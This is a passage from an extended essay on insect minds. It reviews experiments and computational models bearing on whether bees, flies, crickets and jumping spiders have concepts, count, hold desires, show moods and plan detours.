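Some of that evidence concerns tasks that bees couldn't solve by simply adding up associations. In one, sugar follows odour A or odour B alone, but not the two together. If a bee gave each odour a value of 1 and added them up, the mixture would have a value of 2 and the bee should respond to it most. Bees can learn to respond less to the mixture than to either odour alone, so they must treat it as different from the sum of its parts. Giurfa reports that interfering with the mushroom bodies shows that bees need them for this kind of learning.

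This still involves particular odours that the bee has met before, but a rule about sameness has to apply to new things. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and four colleagues reported that honeybees could learn such a rule. Bees flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a blue disc. Inside, they had to choose between an arm marked with blue and one marked with yellow, and found sugar solution only in the arm that matched the sample. On other visits the sample was yellow, so a bee couldn't succeed by learning that blue was good.

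The experimenters then replaced the colours with vertical or horizontal black-and-white stripes, which the bees had not seen in training. The bees still chose the arm that matched the sample about seven times out of ten. Bees that had learned the task with odours also transferred it to colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whichever arm differed from the sample, and transferred that too.

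The transfer across senses is especially striking because a colour and an odour have no sensory features in common. It is hard to see how a bee could have carried the rule from one to the other by generalising from how the training stimuli looked or smelled. The two tasks do share the relation between the sample and the correct choice, which is why the experimenters concluded that bees have concepts of sameness and difference.

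But the bees generalised after training with only two stimuli, whereas pigeons usually need training with many pictures before they fully apply a matching rule to new ones. It would be surprising if bees understood sameness better than pigeons do. More likely, bees have some simple way of solving the task that happens to work for any stimulus.

### A mushroom body that notices repetition

Alex Cope and colleagues proposed such a mechanism in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (2018). They built a computer model of the bee's mushroom body and trained it on the same task.

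Their explanation begins with the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which respond less to a stimulus they have just responded to. When a bee sees a blue sample and then looks at the maze's blue and yellow arms, the cells for blue have already been active, so they respond weakly to the blue arm, while the cells for yellow respond strongly to the yellow arm. Total activity is therefore lower when the bee faces the matching arm, whichever colour that is.

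The model can learn to connect particular Kenyon cells with reward, which is how a bee learns that blue means sugar. That doesn't help here, because blue and yellow are rewarded about equally over many visits. The model can also learn from neurons that pool the activity of many Kenyon cells and so respond to the total rather than to any particular stimulus. If sugar regularly follows a low total, the model learns to approach when activity is low, and it chooses the matching arm. If sugar follows a high total, it learns to choose the arm that differs.

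This also explains the transfer. The stripes activate different Kenyon cells from the colours, but repetition lowers the total in the same way. Transfer from odours to colours would work the same way, as long as the pooling neurons receive signals from the cells for both. The model learned about as fast and as well as real bees on this task and on several simpler ones.

Recordings from bees support the first step. Giurfa's review reports that repeatedly presenting an odour reduces the response of the Kenyon cells, although following the odour with sugar prolongs their response. The sample in the maze brings no sugar, so we would expect the reduction there. The recordings don't show that bees use the reduction to solve the task.

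If they do, their success depends on a signal that means something like "I have just met this", which isn't quite the same as a thought that two things are alike. In the maze, the signal picks out the matching option because the sample is the only stimulus the bee has just met. If the bee had recently met both options, both would produce the signal, though only one would match the sample.

A 2005 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues comes close to this. Bees flew through a tunnel past two different patterns before reaching a choice. Only one pattern, identifiable by its position in the tunnel, showed them which option to choose. The bees learned to match that pattern and ignore the other, and they could do this with new patterns. A simple signal for repetition would be weakened for both patterns and would tend to favour the one the bee had passed last. So the bees seem to have remembered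 which pattern was where, at least for the few seconds the task required.

So the mechanism in Cope's model may be part of the explanation, but it probably isn't all of it. A bee that can pick out the relevant sample and compare it with the options is much closer to representing that one thing matches another.

### Combining difference with position

Bees can also learn spatial relations. Aurore Avarguès-Weber and colleagues reported in 2012 that bees could learn two rules at once, one about how two images were arranged and the other that the images had to differ. The bees found sugar at pairs of images in a certain arrangement, for instance one above the other rather than side by side. The images changed during training, but the two in a pair always differed from each other. In later tests with new images, the bees preferred pairs that had the rewarded arrangement and contained two different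 images.

This is relevant to the generality constraint because the bees applied a rule about difference and a rule about position to the same new object. It is also harder to explain with a mechanism that depends on a sample seen a few seconds earlier, because both images were in view together. But a bee might look at one image and then the other. If they were identical, its Kenyon cells would respond less to the second, so the mechanism could still work.

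The way bees look at things can make a task much easier than it seems. Marie Guiraud and colleagues filmed honeybees as they learned a rule about "above" and "below", with one shape that stayed the same and another that changed. The bees typically inspected the lower shape first. If sugar always came when the changing shape was above the constant one, a bee could succeed by checking whether the lower shape was the constant one. It would only need to recognise a familiar shape in a particular place, without any idea of one thing being above another.

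An experimenter can't tell from the number of correct choices which of these a bee is doing. The test has to remove any shortcut the bee's flight path allows, for example by replacing both shapes with new ones. Bees that still chose correctly would have to be using something more general than the constant shape.

### Can bees count?

Similar problems arise in studies of number. In his review, Giurfa credits bees with basic numerical skills, including simple arithmetic and an understanding of zero. The best-known results come from Scarlett Howard and colleagues, who in 2018 trained bees to choose whichever of two pictures had fewer shapes. Every training picture had at least one shape. When the bees then saw an empty picture, they tended to treat it as having fewer shapes than any of the others. In 2019 the team showed bees a set of shapes at the entrance to a maze. The bees had to choose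 a picture with one more shape if the set was blue, or one fewer if it was yellow. After 100 trials they chose correctly more often than chance would predict, even with a starting number they had not seen in training.

It is very hard to change the number of shapes in a picture without changing anything else. Suppose one picture shows two equal discs with a total area of 12 cm², and another shows four smaller equal discs with the same total area. The edges of the two discs add up to about 17 cm, and those of the four discs to about 25 cm. A bee could therefore choose the picture with more edge and appear to be counting. If the experimenter shrinks the four discs until their edges also add up to 17 cm, their total area drops to 6 cm², and the bee could choose by area instead. The pictures may also differ in how far the shapes spread out and how finely patterned they look.

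HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues tested this in 2021. They trained bees with pictures like those in earlier number studies, and the bees did well. But further tests that set number against these other features showed that the bees had learned the other features. A simple network that used only those features could also do the training task, and it reproduced some results that other researchers had taken as signs of counting.

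These results show that bees don't necessarily use number when another feature will do, but not that they can't use it. Bees also have coarse vision, so a difference in fine pattern that a computer can measure in a photograph may be invisible to a bee until it comes very close. A critic who explains a result by one of these other features has to show that the bee could detect the feature from where it chose, and that the feature would have led it to the right answer.

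Another way around the problem is to present the items one at a time. In 2008 Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan trained bees to find food in a tunnel after passing a certain number of landmarks. They varied the distances between landmarks so the bees couldn't succeed by flying a fixed distance. Bees could learn to look for food at any landmark up to the fourth, and they carried this over to a different kind of landmark. No single picture contained all the landmarks, so total edge and area can't explain the result in the same way. The bees seem to have kept some kind of running total.

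### Counting with four neurons

Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed in 2019 that keeping a running total needs little machinery. They noticed that bees in number experiments often fly close to a picture and inspect the shapes one by one, rather than judging the whole from a distance. These movements turn a complicated image into a simple series of events. Each time the bee's view passes over a shape, the signal from its eyes changes and then changes back.

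Vasas and Chittka built a network of four artificial neurons that could use this series to estimate number. The network treats each passing shape as one event, whatever its size, and keeps a level of activity that rises with each event. At the end of the scan, the level corresponds to the number of shapes that went by. The network can learn which level goes with sugar, or compare two levels to choose the larger or smaller number.

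An empty picture would then produce no events, so the level would stay where it began, below the level for one shape. A bee that had learned to choose the lower level would choose the empty picture without any separate idea of nothing. This makes the behaviour less impressive than the phrase "understanding of zero" suggests, though the bee would still have placed the empty picture at the correct end of a scale.

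The network counts correctly only if the bee passes over every shape exactly once, and something else has to make sure of that. This is easy in a tunnel, where the landmarks come in order, but harder when shapes are scattered over a picture. A complete explanation of how bees count would therefore need more than four neurons. Still, four neurons did the part of the task that looked most like abstract thought.

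### Does a small circuit explain a concept away?

One response to these models is that bees don't have the concepts after all. If four neurons can count, then neither counting nor succeeding in the experiments requires a concept of number. Another response is that the models show how a concept of number could be simple enough for a bee to have. Every concept must have some underlying mechanism, so finding one isn't by itself evidence that bees lack the concept.

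The answer differs between the two models. In Cope's model, total activity is low when the bee has recently met a stimulus, and equally low whether the bee met it as the sample or somewhere else a moment before. Nothing in the model identifies which two things are the same. The model therefore explains how a bee could pass the original test without a concept of sameness, and we need the tunnel experiment with two patterns to show that bees can do better.

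In Vasas and Chittka's network, the level of activity represents the number of items, by the same definition that applied to an ant's home vector. It stays the same when the items change in size or shape, it is wrong if the scan misses an item, and the network uses it because it corresponds to the number. It is simple, approximate and limited to small numbers, but a representation can be all of these.

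A representation of number isn't yet a concept of number, for the same reason that the digger wasp's measurement of her tower isn't a concept of length. To be a concept, the "three" would have to recur in other thoughts. On the evidence so far, bees could be using one tally to find food at the third landmark and another, unconnected tally to choose a picture with three shapes.

The transfer from odours to colours suggests how to look for a connection. Experimenters could train one group of bees to find food at the third landmark in a tunnel and another group to find it at the second. They could then give both groups their first choice between a picture with two shapes and a picture with three. If each group preferred the number it had learned in the tunnel, the bees would be applying the same representation of number to shapes in a new setting. A small network could also do this if both tasks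 could use its tally, but by the weak constraint it would then have one of the things that a concept requires.

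## Do insects want anything? Learned value, trade-offs, play and mood

A bee that knows where food is will fly there only if something motivates it. On a belief-desire explanation, the bee has a goal, such as getting nectar, and uses what it knows to reach it. Two simpler explanations are possible. The bee might have learned that a smell or colour is good without storing anything about what makes it good. Or it might be in a state something like a good mood, which makes it quicker to approach anything promising. In ordinary foraging, any of the three could lead it to the same flowers.

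### How a smell becomes good or bad

Most of what biologists know about learned value in insects comes from the fruit fly's mushroom body, where each smell excites a small set of Kenyon cells that connect to output neurons. In 2014 Aso and colleagues made selected types of output neuron sensitive to light, then lit part of an arena. Flies gathered in the lit part if the light activated some types and left it if the light activated others. Activating several types together had a roughly additive effect. So whether a fly approaches a smell seems to depend on the balance between output neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance.

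Learning tips this balance by weakening connections. Suppose a new smell drives both kinds of output neuron equally, at 10 units each. If the fly finds sugar while smelling it, dopamine neurons release dopamine around the avoidance neurons, and the active Kenyon cells' connections to those neurons weaken. Next time, the smell might drive approach at 10 and avoidance at only 4, so the fly goes towards it. An electric shock has the opposite effect because it triggers dopamine release around the approach neurons. Most other smells keep their old value because they excite different Kenyon cells.

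A hungry fly that has learned that a smell comes with sugar will go towards the smell, but a fly that has just eaten mostly ignores it. In 2009, Michael Krashes and colleagues traced this partly to a few dopamine neurons that stop a fed fly from acting on the memory. In a hungry fly, a signalling molecule inhibits these neurons. When the experimenters blocked the neurons in fed flies, the flies went to the smell as if they were hungry, so eating hadn't erased the memory. When they activated the neurons in hungry flies, the flies ignored the smell.

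### Learning from surprise

Many theories of learning hold that the value of a smell changes most when the reward is surprising. They measure surprise by the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1972. For a single smell, it amounts to this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

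Suppose a drop of sugar counts as a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The smell's value starts at 0 and changes over three trials with sugar as follows.

| Trial | Reward expected | Reward received | Prediction error | Value of the smell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The smell gains less value each time because the sugar is less surprising. If no sugar arrives on a fourth trial, the error is −0.875 and the value falls to about 0.44.

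When two stimuli occur together, the rule adds their values to get the expected reward. Suppose that after the third trial the experimenter shows a light along with the smell, and sugar follows as usual. The animal already expects 0.875, so the error is 0.125 and the light gains a value of only about 0.06. If the light had accompanied the smell from the beginning, it would have gained 0.5 on the first trial. This effect, called blocking, is evidence for learning from prediction errors, because if each pairing simply strengthened a link, the light would gain as much as any other new stimulus.

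Mizunami reports that crickets show blocking. Drug experiments suggest that neurons releasing octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline, signal the prediction error when crickets learn about rewards. Some experiments have failed to find blocking in fruit flies, but the modeller James Bennett and two colleagues argued in 2021 that flies might still learn from prediction errors. In earlier models of the mushroom body, dopamine neurons signalled how good or bad an event was. In the 2021 model, output neurons send their current prediction to the dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between that prediction and the actual outcome. The model reproduced a broad range of learning experiments, including some without blocking. Blocking may be absent because a mixture of two smells can excite different Kenyon cells than either smell does alone, so a prediction learned for one smell may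 carry over to the mixture only in part. However, the modellers had to propose additional connections to explain more of the recordings from real neurons, so their model is a good account of how flies behave but a less certain account of how their neurons produce that behaviour.

Recordings from honeybees add something the rule leaves out. Sands, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning*, placed an electrode in the antennal lobe of each of 18 bees and measured four signalling chemicals at once, ten times a second. They puffed an odour at each bee for four seconds and touched its antennae with sugar solution one second after the puff began. Ten bees learned to put out their proboscis at the odour alone after three to eight pairings, and the other eight never did.

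Among the ten learners, the fastest to learn had the earliest and largest rise in octopamine relative to tyramine, which the body converts into octopamine. This difference appeared the first time the bees smelled the odour, before it had been paired with sugar. It probably reflects how ready each bee was to learn, because it can't have been an error in predicting sugar from that odour. Sands and colleagues say they can't yet tell which of the chemicals signals reward, and they leave experiments on prediction errors for later. Their comparison of learners with non-learners is also weaker than their comparison among learners, because one of the two laboratories supplied seven of the eight non-learners but only half of the learners.

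### Is a learned value a desire?

The value in the table is a single number attached to a smell, which psychologists call a cached value. It sums up how good things have been when the smell was present, but doesn't record whether the good thing was sugar, water or a mate. It might represent the smell as good, which is part of what Carruthers now requires of a desire. But it doesn't represent sugar, which is what a hungry fly needs to eat.

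Outcome devaluation can test whether a fly is acting on a cached value or a goal. Suppose a fly has learned the value of 0.875 and then eats its fill somewhere else. The rule changes the value only when the fly meets the smell again, so the value stays at 0.875 and the fly should approach as keenly as before. If the smell instead reminds the fly of sugar, and it responds according to what sugar is worth to it now, it should lose interest straight away.

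Crickets, honeybees and fruit flies all show this loss of interest. Crickets that had learned that an odour came with water lost interest in the odour after drinking their fill, unless several days of training had turned the response into a habit. Mizunami also reviews the honeybee and fruit fly results below. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports the result with a living companion.

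| Insect | What it had learned | How experimenters devalued the reward | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket | An odour, from training with a living companion | They let it drink its fill | It preferred the odour less than thirsty crickets did |
| Honeybee | An odour comes with sugar | They paired the sugar with bitter quinine | It responded less to the odour |
| Fruit fly | An odour comes with sugar or water | They gave it as much of that reward as it would take | It responded less to the odour |

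In 2019 Mizunami and colleagues found that blocking octopamine with a drug could have the same effect on crickets as a long drink. After four training trials, thirsty crickets lost their preference for the odour if the experimenters gave them the drug just before the test. After three days of training, the drug had no effect. The team explains this with a model in which the odour at first produces a response only if it activates both a direct link to the response and octopamine neurons that signal the current value of water. Drinking silences the octopamine neurons, but with enough training the direct link becomes strong enough to work without them. Nobody has yet identified this circuit in a cricket.

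With more training, the cricket's habit became less tied to the lighting in which it formed, whereas habits in rats and people generally become more tied to the place where they formed. Crickets trained in the light for one day responded less to the odour in the dark, but after three days of training they responded equally well in both. Rats have shown similar signs of habit after this sort of training, in which the reward comes whatever the animal does, although Mizunami wrote in 2021 that no animal other than the cricket was known to form habits this way. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* describes rats that learned to associate a flavour with sugar. After short training, rats that had already had plenty of sugar no longer preferred the flavour, but after long training they still did.

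A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that crickets want water. Thirst might only switch on a learned response, which stays off when the cricket doesn't need water. No part of the cricket would then have to represent water as a goal.

This is harder to say about the honeybees, because quinine doesn't satisfy a bee's hunger. Those bees presumably still needed food when they stopped responding to the odour, so that particular food had become less valuable to them. But the bitter taste might have made them reluctant to extend their proboscis to anything. In a stricter test, researchers would teach a bee that one odour means sugar and another means pollen, and then spoil only the sugar.

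Fruit flies have come close to passing such a test. Bhagyashree Senapati and colleagues reported in 2019 that hunger and thirst act on different dopamine neurons in the mushroom body. Thirsty flies act on the memory of a smell that came with water, and hungry flies on the memory of a smell that came with sugar. The fly must therefore store something about which kind of reward each smell predicts. A thirsty fly also moves towards humid air, while a fly that has drunk enough avoids it. Thirst thus affects how the fly responds both to what it has learned and to what it senses directly. A separate mechanism controlling each response could produce this too, but as the number of mechanisms grows, it becomes more natural to say that the fly has a goal and uses whatever information is relevant to it.

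None of these insects had to learn that its own action produced the reward, so the results don't meet Heyes and Dickinson's full standard. They do show that an insect's response to a smell can depend on what the smell predicts and what that outcome is currently worth to the insect.

### Heat against sugar

An animal with several goals sometimes has to give up one for another. Even taste involves a simple trade-off of this kind. Wright, Mustard and colleagues (2010) found in *Parallel Reinforcement Pathways for Conditioned Food Aversions in the Honeybee* that bees fed beforehand were more sensitive to toxins in sugar solution than hungry bees were.

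In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees drink from feeders of two colours. Feeders of one colour always held 40% sugar solution and were heated to 55 °C, a temperature bees normally avoid. Feeders of the other colour were unheated and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% sugar, depending on the test. When all the feeders held 40%, the bees avoided the hot ones. The weaker the sugar in the unheated feeders, the more the bees drank from the hot ones. They used the learned colours to decide, so the weighing of heat against sugar must have happened in the brain and not just in the nerves that detect heat.

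Researchers often treat such trade-offs as a sign of pain, because a reflex would make the bee withdraw from the heat regardless of what else was on offer. But simple arithmetic can produce the same choices. Suppose each percentage point of sugar adds one unit to a feeder's value and heat subtracts 15. The hot feeder, with 40% sugar, is then worth 25, so the bee should prefer an unheated feeder with 30% or 40% sugar but choose the hot one over an unheated feeder with 10% or 20%. If each choice is partly random, the bees' preference will shift gradually as the sugar in the unheated feeder changes, as it did in the real bees.

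A bee could do this with two cached values, one for each colour, without representing sugar or heat when it chose. The fly's mushroom body, where approach and avoidance compete, looks well suited to this. The experiment is still good evidence that bees measure different kinds of good and bad on one scale, which is what Carruthers means when he calls pleasure and displeasure a common currency for decisions. To show that the bees were pursuing sugar as a goal, an experimenter would have to change how much they valued sugar before they chose.

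### Bees that roll balls

If insects value things that meet no bodily need, they might want more than sugar, water and a cool place to stand. Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bumblebees a clear path from their nest to a feeding area, with small wooden balls lying loose on one side and fixed in place on the other. The bees often left the path to grip and roll the loose balls, though this never brought them any food. Some bees did it once, and one did it 117 times.

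The team then let 42 other bees spend time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two colours, with no balls in either chamber, they preferred the colour where the balls had been. Chittka and colleagues point out that young bees rolled balls more than older ones did, just as the young of many vertebrates play more than adults. They also mention that some fruit flies choose to ride a small carousel.

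The bees may have been practising movements they use on flowers, or performing an innate routine that a small round object happens to trigger. Either would explain why a bee rolls a ball when it meets one, but not so easily why the bees went back to the colour, since the chamber no longer held any balls. Rolling must have been rewarding in some way, whatever its evolutionary purpose.

However, a cached value is enough to explain the colour preference. If rolling a ball counts as a reward of 1, the prediction-error rule will attach a value to the chamber just as it does to a smell that comes with sugar. The bees might have entered expecting balls, or just because they liked the colour. To test this, researchers could let the bees discover, in a different place, that the balls no longer rolled. If the bees then lost interest in the coloured chamber, they had probably been going there for the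 balls. Until someone runs this test, the existing experiment shows that bees find rolling balls rewarding for its own sake, but not that they go to the chamber in order to do it.

### Pessimistic and optimistic bees

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when an outcome is uncertain, and psychologists have turned this into a test for animals. They teach an animal that one signal means something good and another means something bad, put it in a good or bad situation, and see how it responds to signals between the two.

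Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) were the first to use this test on insects, in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*. They put honeybees in harnesses and trained them on two blends of the same two odours, hexanol and octanone. The blend that was mostly octanone came with strong sugar solution. The blend that was mostly hexanol came with quinine or, for some bees, weak sugar solution. After six trials with each blend, the experimenters shook half the bees for a minute to simulate a honey badger digging up their nest. Then they tested all the bees with both blends and three mixtures in between.

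The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 undisturbed bees to extend their proboscis in response to the bad blend and the mixture most similar to it. They were just as likely to respond to the good blend, so shaking hadn't made them generally unwilling or unable to respond. Other shaken bees had less dopamine, octopamine and serotonin in their blood.

If shaking made bees pessimistic, shaken and undisturbed bees should have differed most when the signal was ambiguous. Instead, they differed most at the bad blend, whose meaning they had been taught. Some of the undisturbed bees still responded to it as if it signalled strong sugar, so the shaken bees were more accurate. Shaking might therefore have improved their judgement rather than made them pessimistic. The blend with more hexanol was also the bad one for every bee, so shaking might have put bees off hexanol in particular. Bateson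 and colleagues had no reason to think it would, but their design can't exclude it.

They argue that it would be inconsistent to accept the test as evidence of anxiety in dogs or rats but reject it in bees, though they don't claim that the bees felt anything. Their argument is reasonable, but it could also be a reason to trust the test less in dogs.

Olga Procenko and two colleagues ran a better version of the test in 2024. Their bumblebees had to go to one chamber when they saw the colour for a high reward, and to another when they saw the colour for a low reward. Because both choices required a response, a bee that was just less willing to respond wouldn't have favoured either chamber. When the colour was in between, bees that had been through a stressful experience chose the high-reward chamber less often than the others. Procenko and her colleagues concluded that the stressed bees had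 a lower expectation of high rewards, which makes the result good evidence of pessimism. But an expectation is about how things are or will be, so stress seems to have changed the bees' information rather than what they wanted.

In an experiment published in 2016, researchers tested bumblebees for optimism. They trained 24 bees to enter a small cylinder for sugar under a placard of one colour on one side of an arena, and to ignore a cylinder that held only water under a placard of another colour on the other side. Before the test, half of the bees found a tiny drop of strong sugar solution on their way in. These bees entered the cylinder sooner than the others when the placard was halfway between the two familiar ones in both colour and position. The two groups did not clearly differ at the other two intermediate placards, each of which was closer to one of the familiar ones.

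Other tests made it less likely that the sugar had just made the bees more active. Bees that drank it flew no faster and were no quicker to explore placards that weren't in between the familiar ones. In another test, a padded clamp held each of 35 bees for three seconds, roughly as a crab spider would. The bees that had drunk the unexpected sugar went back to foraging sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine removed both effects of the sugar.

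The drug result is less informative than it may appear. *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling* warns that blocking dopamine throughout the brain doesn't isolate a system for reward, because dopamine also affects how alert bees are and how much they move. Another explanation is that a taste of sugar briefly makes bees more motivated to feed. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is also a mental state. They may be right, but it matters which state it is. A desire for nectar is directed at nectar, whereas a bee that was more willing to try whatever came next wouldn't need to have anything in mind, whether or not we called its condition a mood.

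### Can a good mood spread?

A team led by J. Romero-Gonzalez reported in 2025 that bumblebees can pick up a positive state from one another. Mendl (2026) describes the experiments in *Shared feelings*. Bees learned that artificial flowers of one colour held sugar and those of another held only water. Before the test, some bees found a drop of strong sugar solution in the entrance tunnel. These bees then visited flowers of a colour halfway between the two sooner than bees that had found nothing, with 24 bees in each group.

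To check that the sugar hadn't merely excited the bees, the team used a T-shaped maze with 48 bees in each group. For some bees, a blue maze meant 50% sugar solution in the right arm, and a green maze meant 30% in the left arm. When the maze was an intermediate colour, bees that had just drunk the sugar were more likely than the others to choose the arm for the stronger solution. Excitement would not have helped them choose between left and right. But the drop was strong sugar solution, so its taste might have reminded them of the arm where they had found strong sugar before.

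In the main experiment, some bees got no sugar but spent 30 seconds with a bee that had just drunk some. They visited the halfway flowers as quickly as bees that had drunk sugar themselves, and more quickly than bees whose companion had drunk nothing. The effect disappeared in the dark, which suggests that the bees had to see each other. It occurred through a long transparent partition but not a short one. The team suggests that the long partition forced the bees to stay closer together. Mendl is not fully satisfied with this explanation and recommends measuring how much time the bees spent close to each other.

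These bees differed from the others in how quickly they visited a flower. According to Mendl, the team used the T-shaped maze to test only the effect of drinking sugar, not the effect of meeting a bee that had drunk some. A bee that has just drunk sugar may well move about more, which might have made its companion livelier. The experiment shows that one bee can change how another responds to an uncertain signal, but not whether a positive state or just excitement spread between them.

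### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between wanting something and liking it, because an animal may be driven to eat a food without enjoying it. They measure liking by watching facial reactions. Rats and human babies stick out their tongues at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, and *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that researchers have adapted these reactions into a standard test.

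The evidence for wanting in honeybees is disputed. In *Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a dopamine system in the honeybee brain that resembles the one for wanting in mammals. According to Mesa's *Dopamine Drives Bee Desires*, the bees' dopamine rose while they searched for food and fell once they found it. In *Comment on "Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling"*, Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023) questioned both the measurements and the interpretation. Su and Giurfa (2023) answered for the original team in *Response to comment on Food Wanting is Mediated by Transient Activation*. Even if the measurements are right, a chemical that rises during every search indicates how strongly a bee is driven to forage, but not whether it is looking for nectar or water.

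In 2026, Yonghe Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of liking in bumblebees. They filmed bees from 18 colonies tasting plain, sweet, salty and bitter water, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats*. The bees kept extending and retracting their tongues after they had finished a drop of sugar solution. After tasting salty or bitter water, they backed away, shook their heads and wiped their mouthparts.

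These movements might be reflexes to particular chemicals. To test this, the team warmed bees to 40 °C until they were dehydrated, then offered them the dilute salt water again. Barron (2026), who worked on the study, reports in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* that the bees now drank it thirstily and made the tongue movements that usually follow sugar.

The experimenters also separated the tongue movements from the willingness to drink. According to Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026), they made sugar less attractive by mixing it with salt, offering it to bees that were nearly full, or offering a weak solution straight after a strong one. The bees almost always drank, but they rarely moved their tongues afterwards. Drugs also separated the two. Dopamine and octopamine made bees keener to feed without increasing the tongue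 movements. A substance related to the active ingredients of cannabis increased the movements but, as Smithsonian magazine reports, made the bees less eager for sugar.

The dehydrated bees' response could still be a reflex, since reflexes can depend on the state of the body. Thirst might simply switch the response to salt from one set of movements to the other. The weak sugar is more interesting because it would normally be a good thing to a bee, so the movements seem to have depended on how it compared with the strong solution the bee had just had. A signal based on that comparison resembles a prediction error, but the same effect could occur if the strong solution had made a nerve less sensitive to sugar.

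If the tongue movements do reflect liking, they show how a bee evaluates food already in its mouth. A desire has to affect behaviour earlier, before the bee reaches the food. Researchers could look for a link between the two with a method already tried on rats. They would teach a bee that an odour means sugar, make the sugar unpleasant, and then present the odour alone. If the bee shook its head at the odour, it would be responding as if it already tasted the spoiled sugar, which would be much better evidence that the odour reminds it of the sugar itself.

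### Which of these states has a goal?

A state with a goal should affect an insect's responses to things connected with that goal, but not its other responses. By this standard, the best evidence comes from devaluation in crickets, honeybees and flies. Flies act on their memory of a smell that came with water when they are thirsty, and of one that came with sugar when they are hungry. These states are each directed at a particular kind of reward and combine with stored information about where that reward is likely to be, so they fit the definition of a desire, though a very simple one.

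Learned values guided the bees that chose between heat and sugar, and those that returned to the chamber where they had rolled balls. Nobody has shown that the sugar or the balls were their goal. The mood studies are even weaker evidence that bees have goals. The bees in the T-shaped maze and in Procenko's chambers seem to have changed what they expected, while the faster or slower responses in the other experiments could come from a general change in how ready the bees were to act.

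Training matters as well as species, because it can turn a cricket's response to an odour into a habit. An experimenter couldn't tell just by watching a thirsty cricket walk to the odour whether it was looking for water or acting out of habit.

The evidence for goals also comes mostly from different experiments than the evidence for beliefs. The strongest signs that insects can use one memory in several ways come from studies of ants and bees finding places, while the devaluation tests involve crickets, flies and harnessed bees responding to smells. If one insect has both abilities, it meets both parts of what Carruthers requires.

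## Planning and new problems: jumping spiders and bumblebees

An insect that flies to a known feeder or approaches a familiar smell is mostly repeating what it has done before. If it has beliefs and desires, they should also help when its usual way of getting food stops working. It could use what it knows about its surroundings to find another way, and plan at least some of the steps before taking them.

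Chained learning can produce the same sequence of actions without a plan. Suppose a rat has learned that pulling a chain lights a lamp, and that pressing a lever while the lamp is lit brings food. It can get the food without representing it, or even the lever, while it pulls the chain. Each step needs only its own cue and a history of reward. To show that an animal plans, experimenters therefore have to demonstrate that it chooses correctly when nothing it can sense marks the right choice, or that it combines steps in an order that has never brought it a reward.

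### Detours to prey that the spider can't see

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* eat other spiders, and sometimes take a long detour to a good attacking position. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested whether *Portia fimbriata* chooses such a route in advance. According to *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, the spider started on a pedestal, from which it could see two trays, one with prey in it. It could reach each tray only along a bent metal rod that rose from the ground. The spider looked around and climbed down. It could no longer see the prey from the ground, but it went to the rod that led to the prey, even when that rod was on the opposite side of the arena.

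In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider in a similar way. From the top of a tower, each spider could see two displays, both too far away to jump to. *Arthropod Intelligence?* reports that one contained lures made from dead spiders and the other contained dead leaves of about the same size. A walkway led to each display, and the apparatus stood in a shallow pan of water, which these spiders avoid. To reach the lures, a spider had to climb down the tower and walk directly away from them.

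All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one, though some spiders had to walk past the wrong one first. A spider that always headed towards the prey, or took the first walkway it came to, would not have done so well. Cross and Jackson conclude that the spiders were using a representation.

The spiders seem to remember what they saw as well as where it was. In a 2017 study, Cross and Jackson let each *Portia africana* look at one or more prey, then take a detour during which it couldn't see them. When the spider saw prey again at the end of the detour, the number had sometimes changed. The spiders behaved differently if one had become two or two had become three, but not if three had become four or six. Changing the size and arrangement of the prey had no significant effect. So the spider's memory includes information about what is at a place, which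 a bee's vector lacks.

### A plan or a way of looking?

A spider could choose the right route without working out all of it. In an experiment published in 1999, Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how *Portia labiata* looks at possible routes before setting out. The spider's main eyes see fine detail in only a small area at a time, so it has to sweep them over the scene. When one of two routes had a gap in it, the spiders came to look more at the complete route, and usually took it.

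Two simple rules could explain how the spiders did this. When a spider's gaze meets a horizontal feature, it follows that feature. When the feature ends, the gaze turns back towards the prey.

Suppose a spider looks at its prey and then follows, with its eyes, a walkway that leads away from it. Its gaze turns back if it reaches a gap, and otherwise continues to where the walkway meets the ground, which is the start of the route. After several sweeps, the spider has spent more time looking at the start of the complete route than at the start of the broken one. If it then walks to the place it has looked at most, it will choose correctly without having compared the routes or stored a series of turns.

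After climbing down, this spider would still need to remember where the walkway starts, but not the rest of the route. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that the spiders in the 15-species experiment seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. It also quotes another detour study of *Portia*, which concluded that the spider "plans the initial stage of its detour" by scanning.

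Other jumping spiders hunt in a similar way. In *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, David Hill found that a spider pursuing prey on a plant first heads for a part of the plant that may give access to the prey. Throughout the pursuit, it remembers the prey's position relative to itself. So the spider does more than follow a single stored direction, because it keeps track of its goal while walking towards something else.

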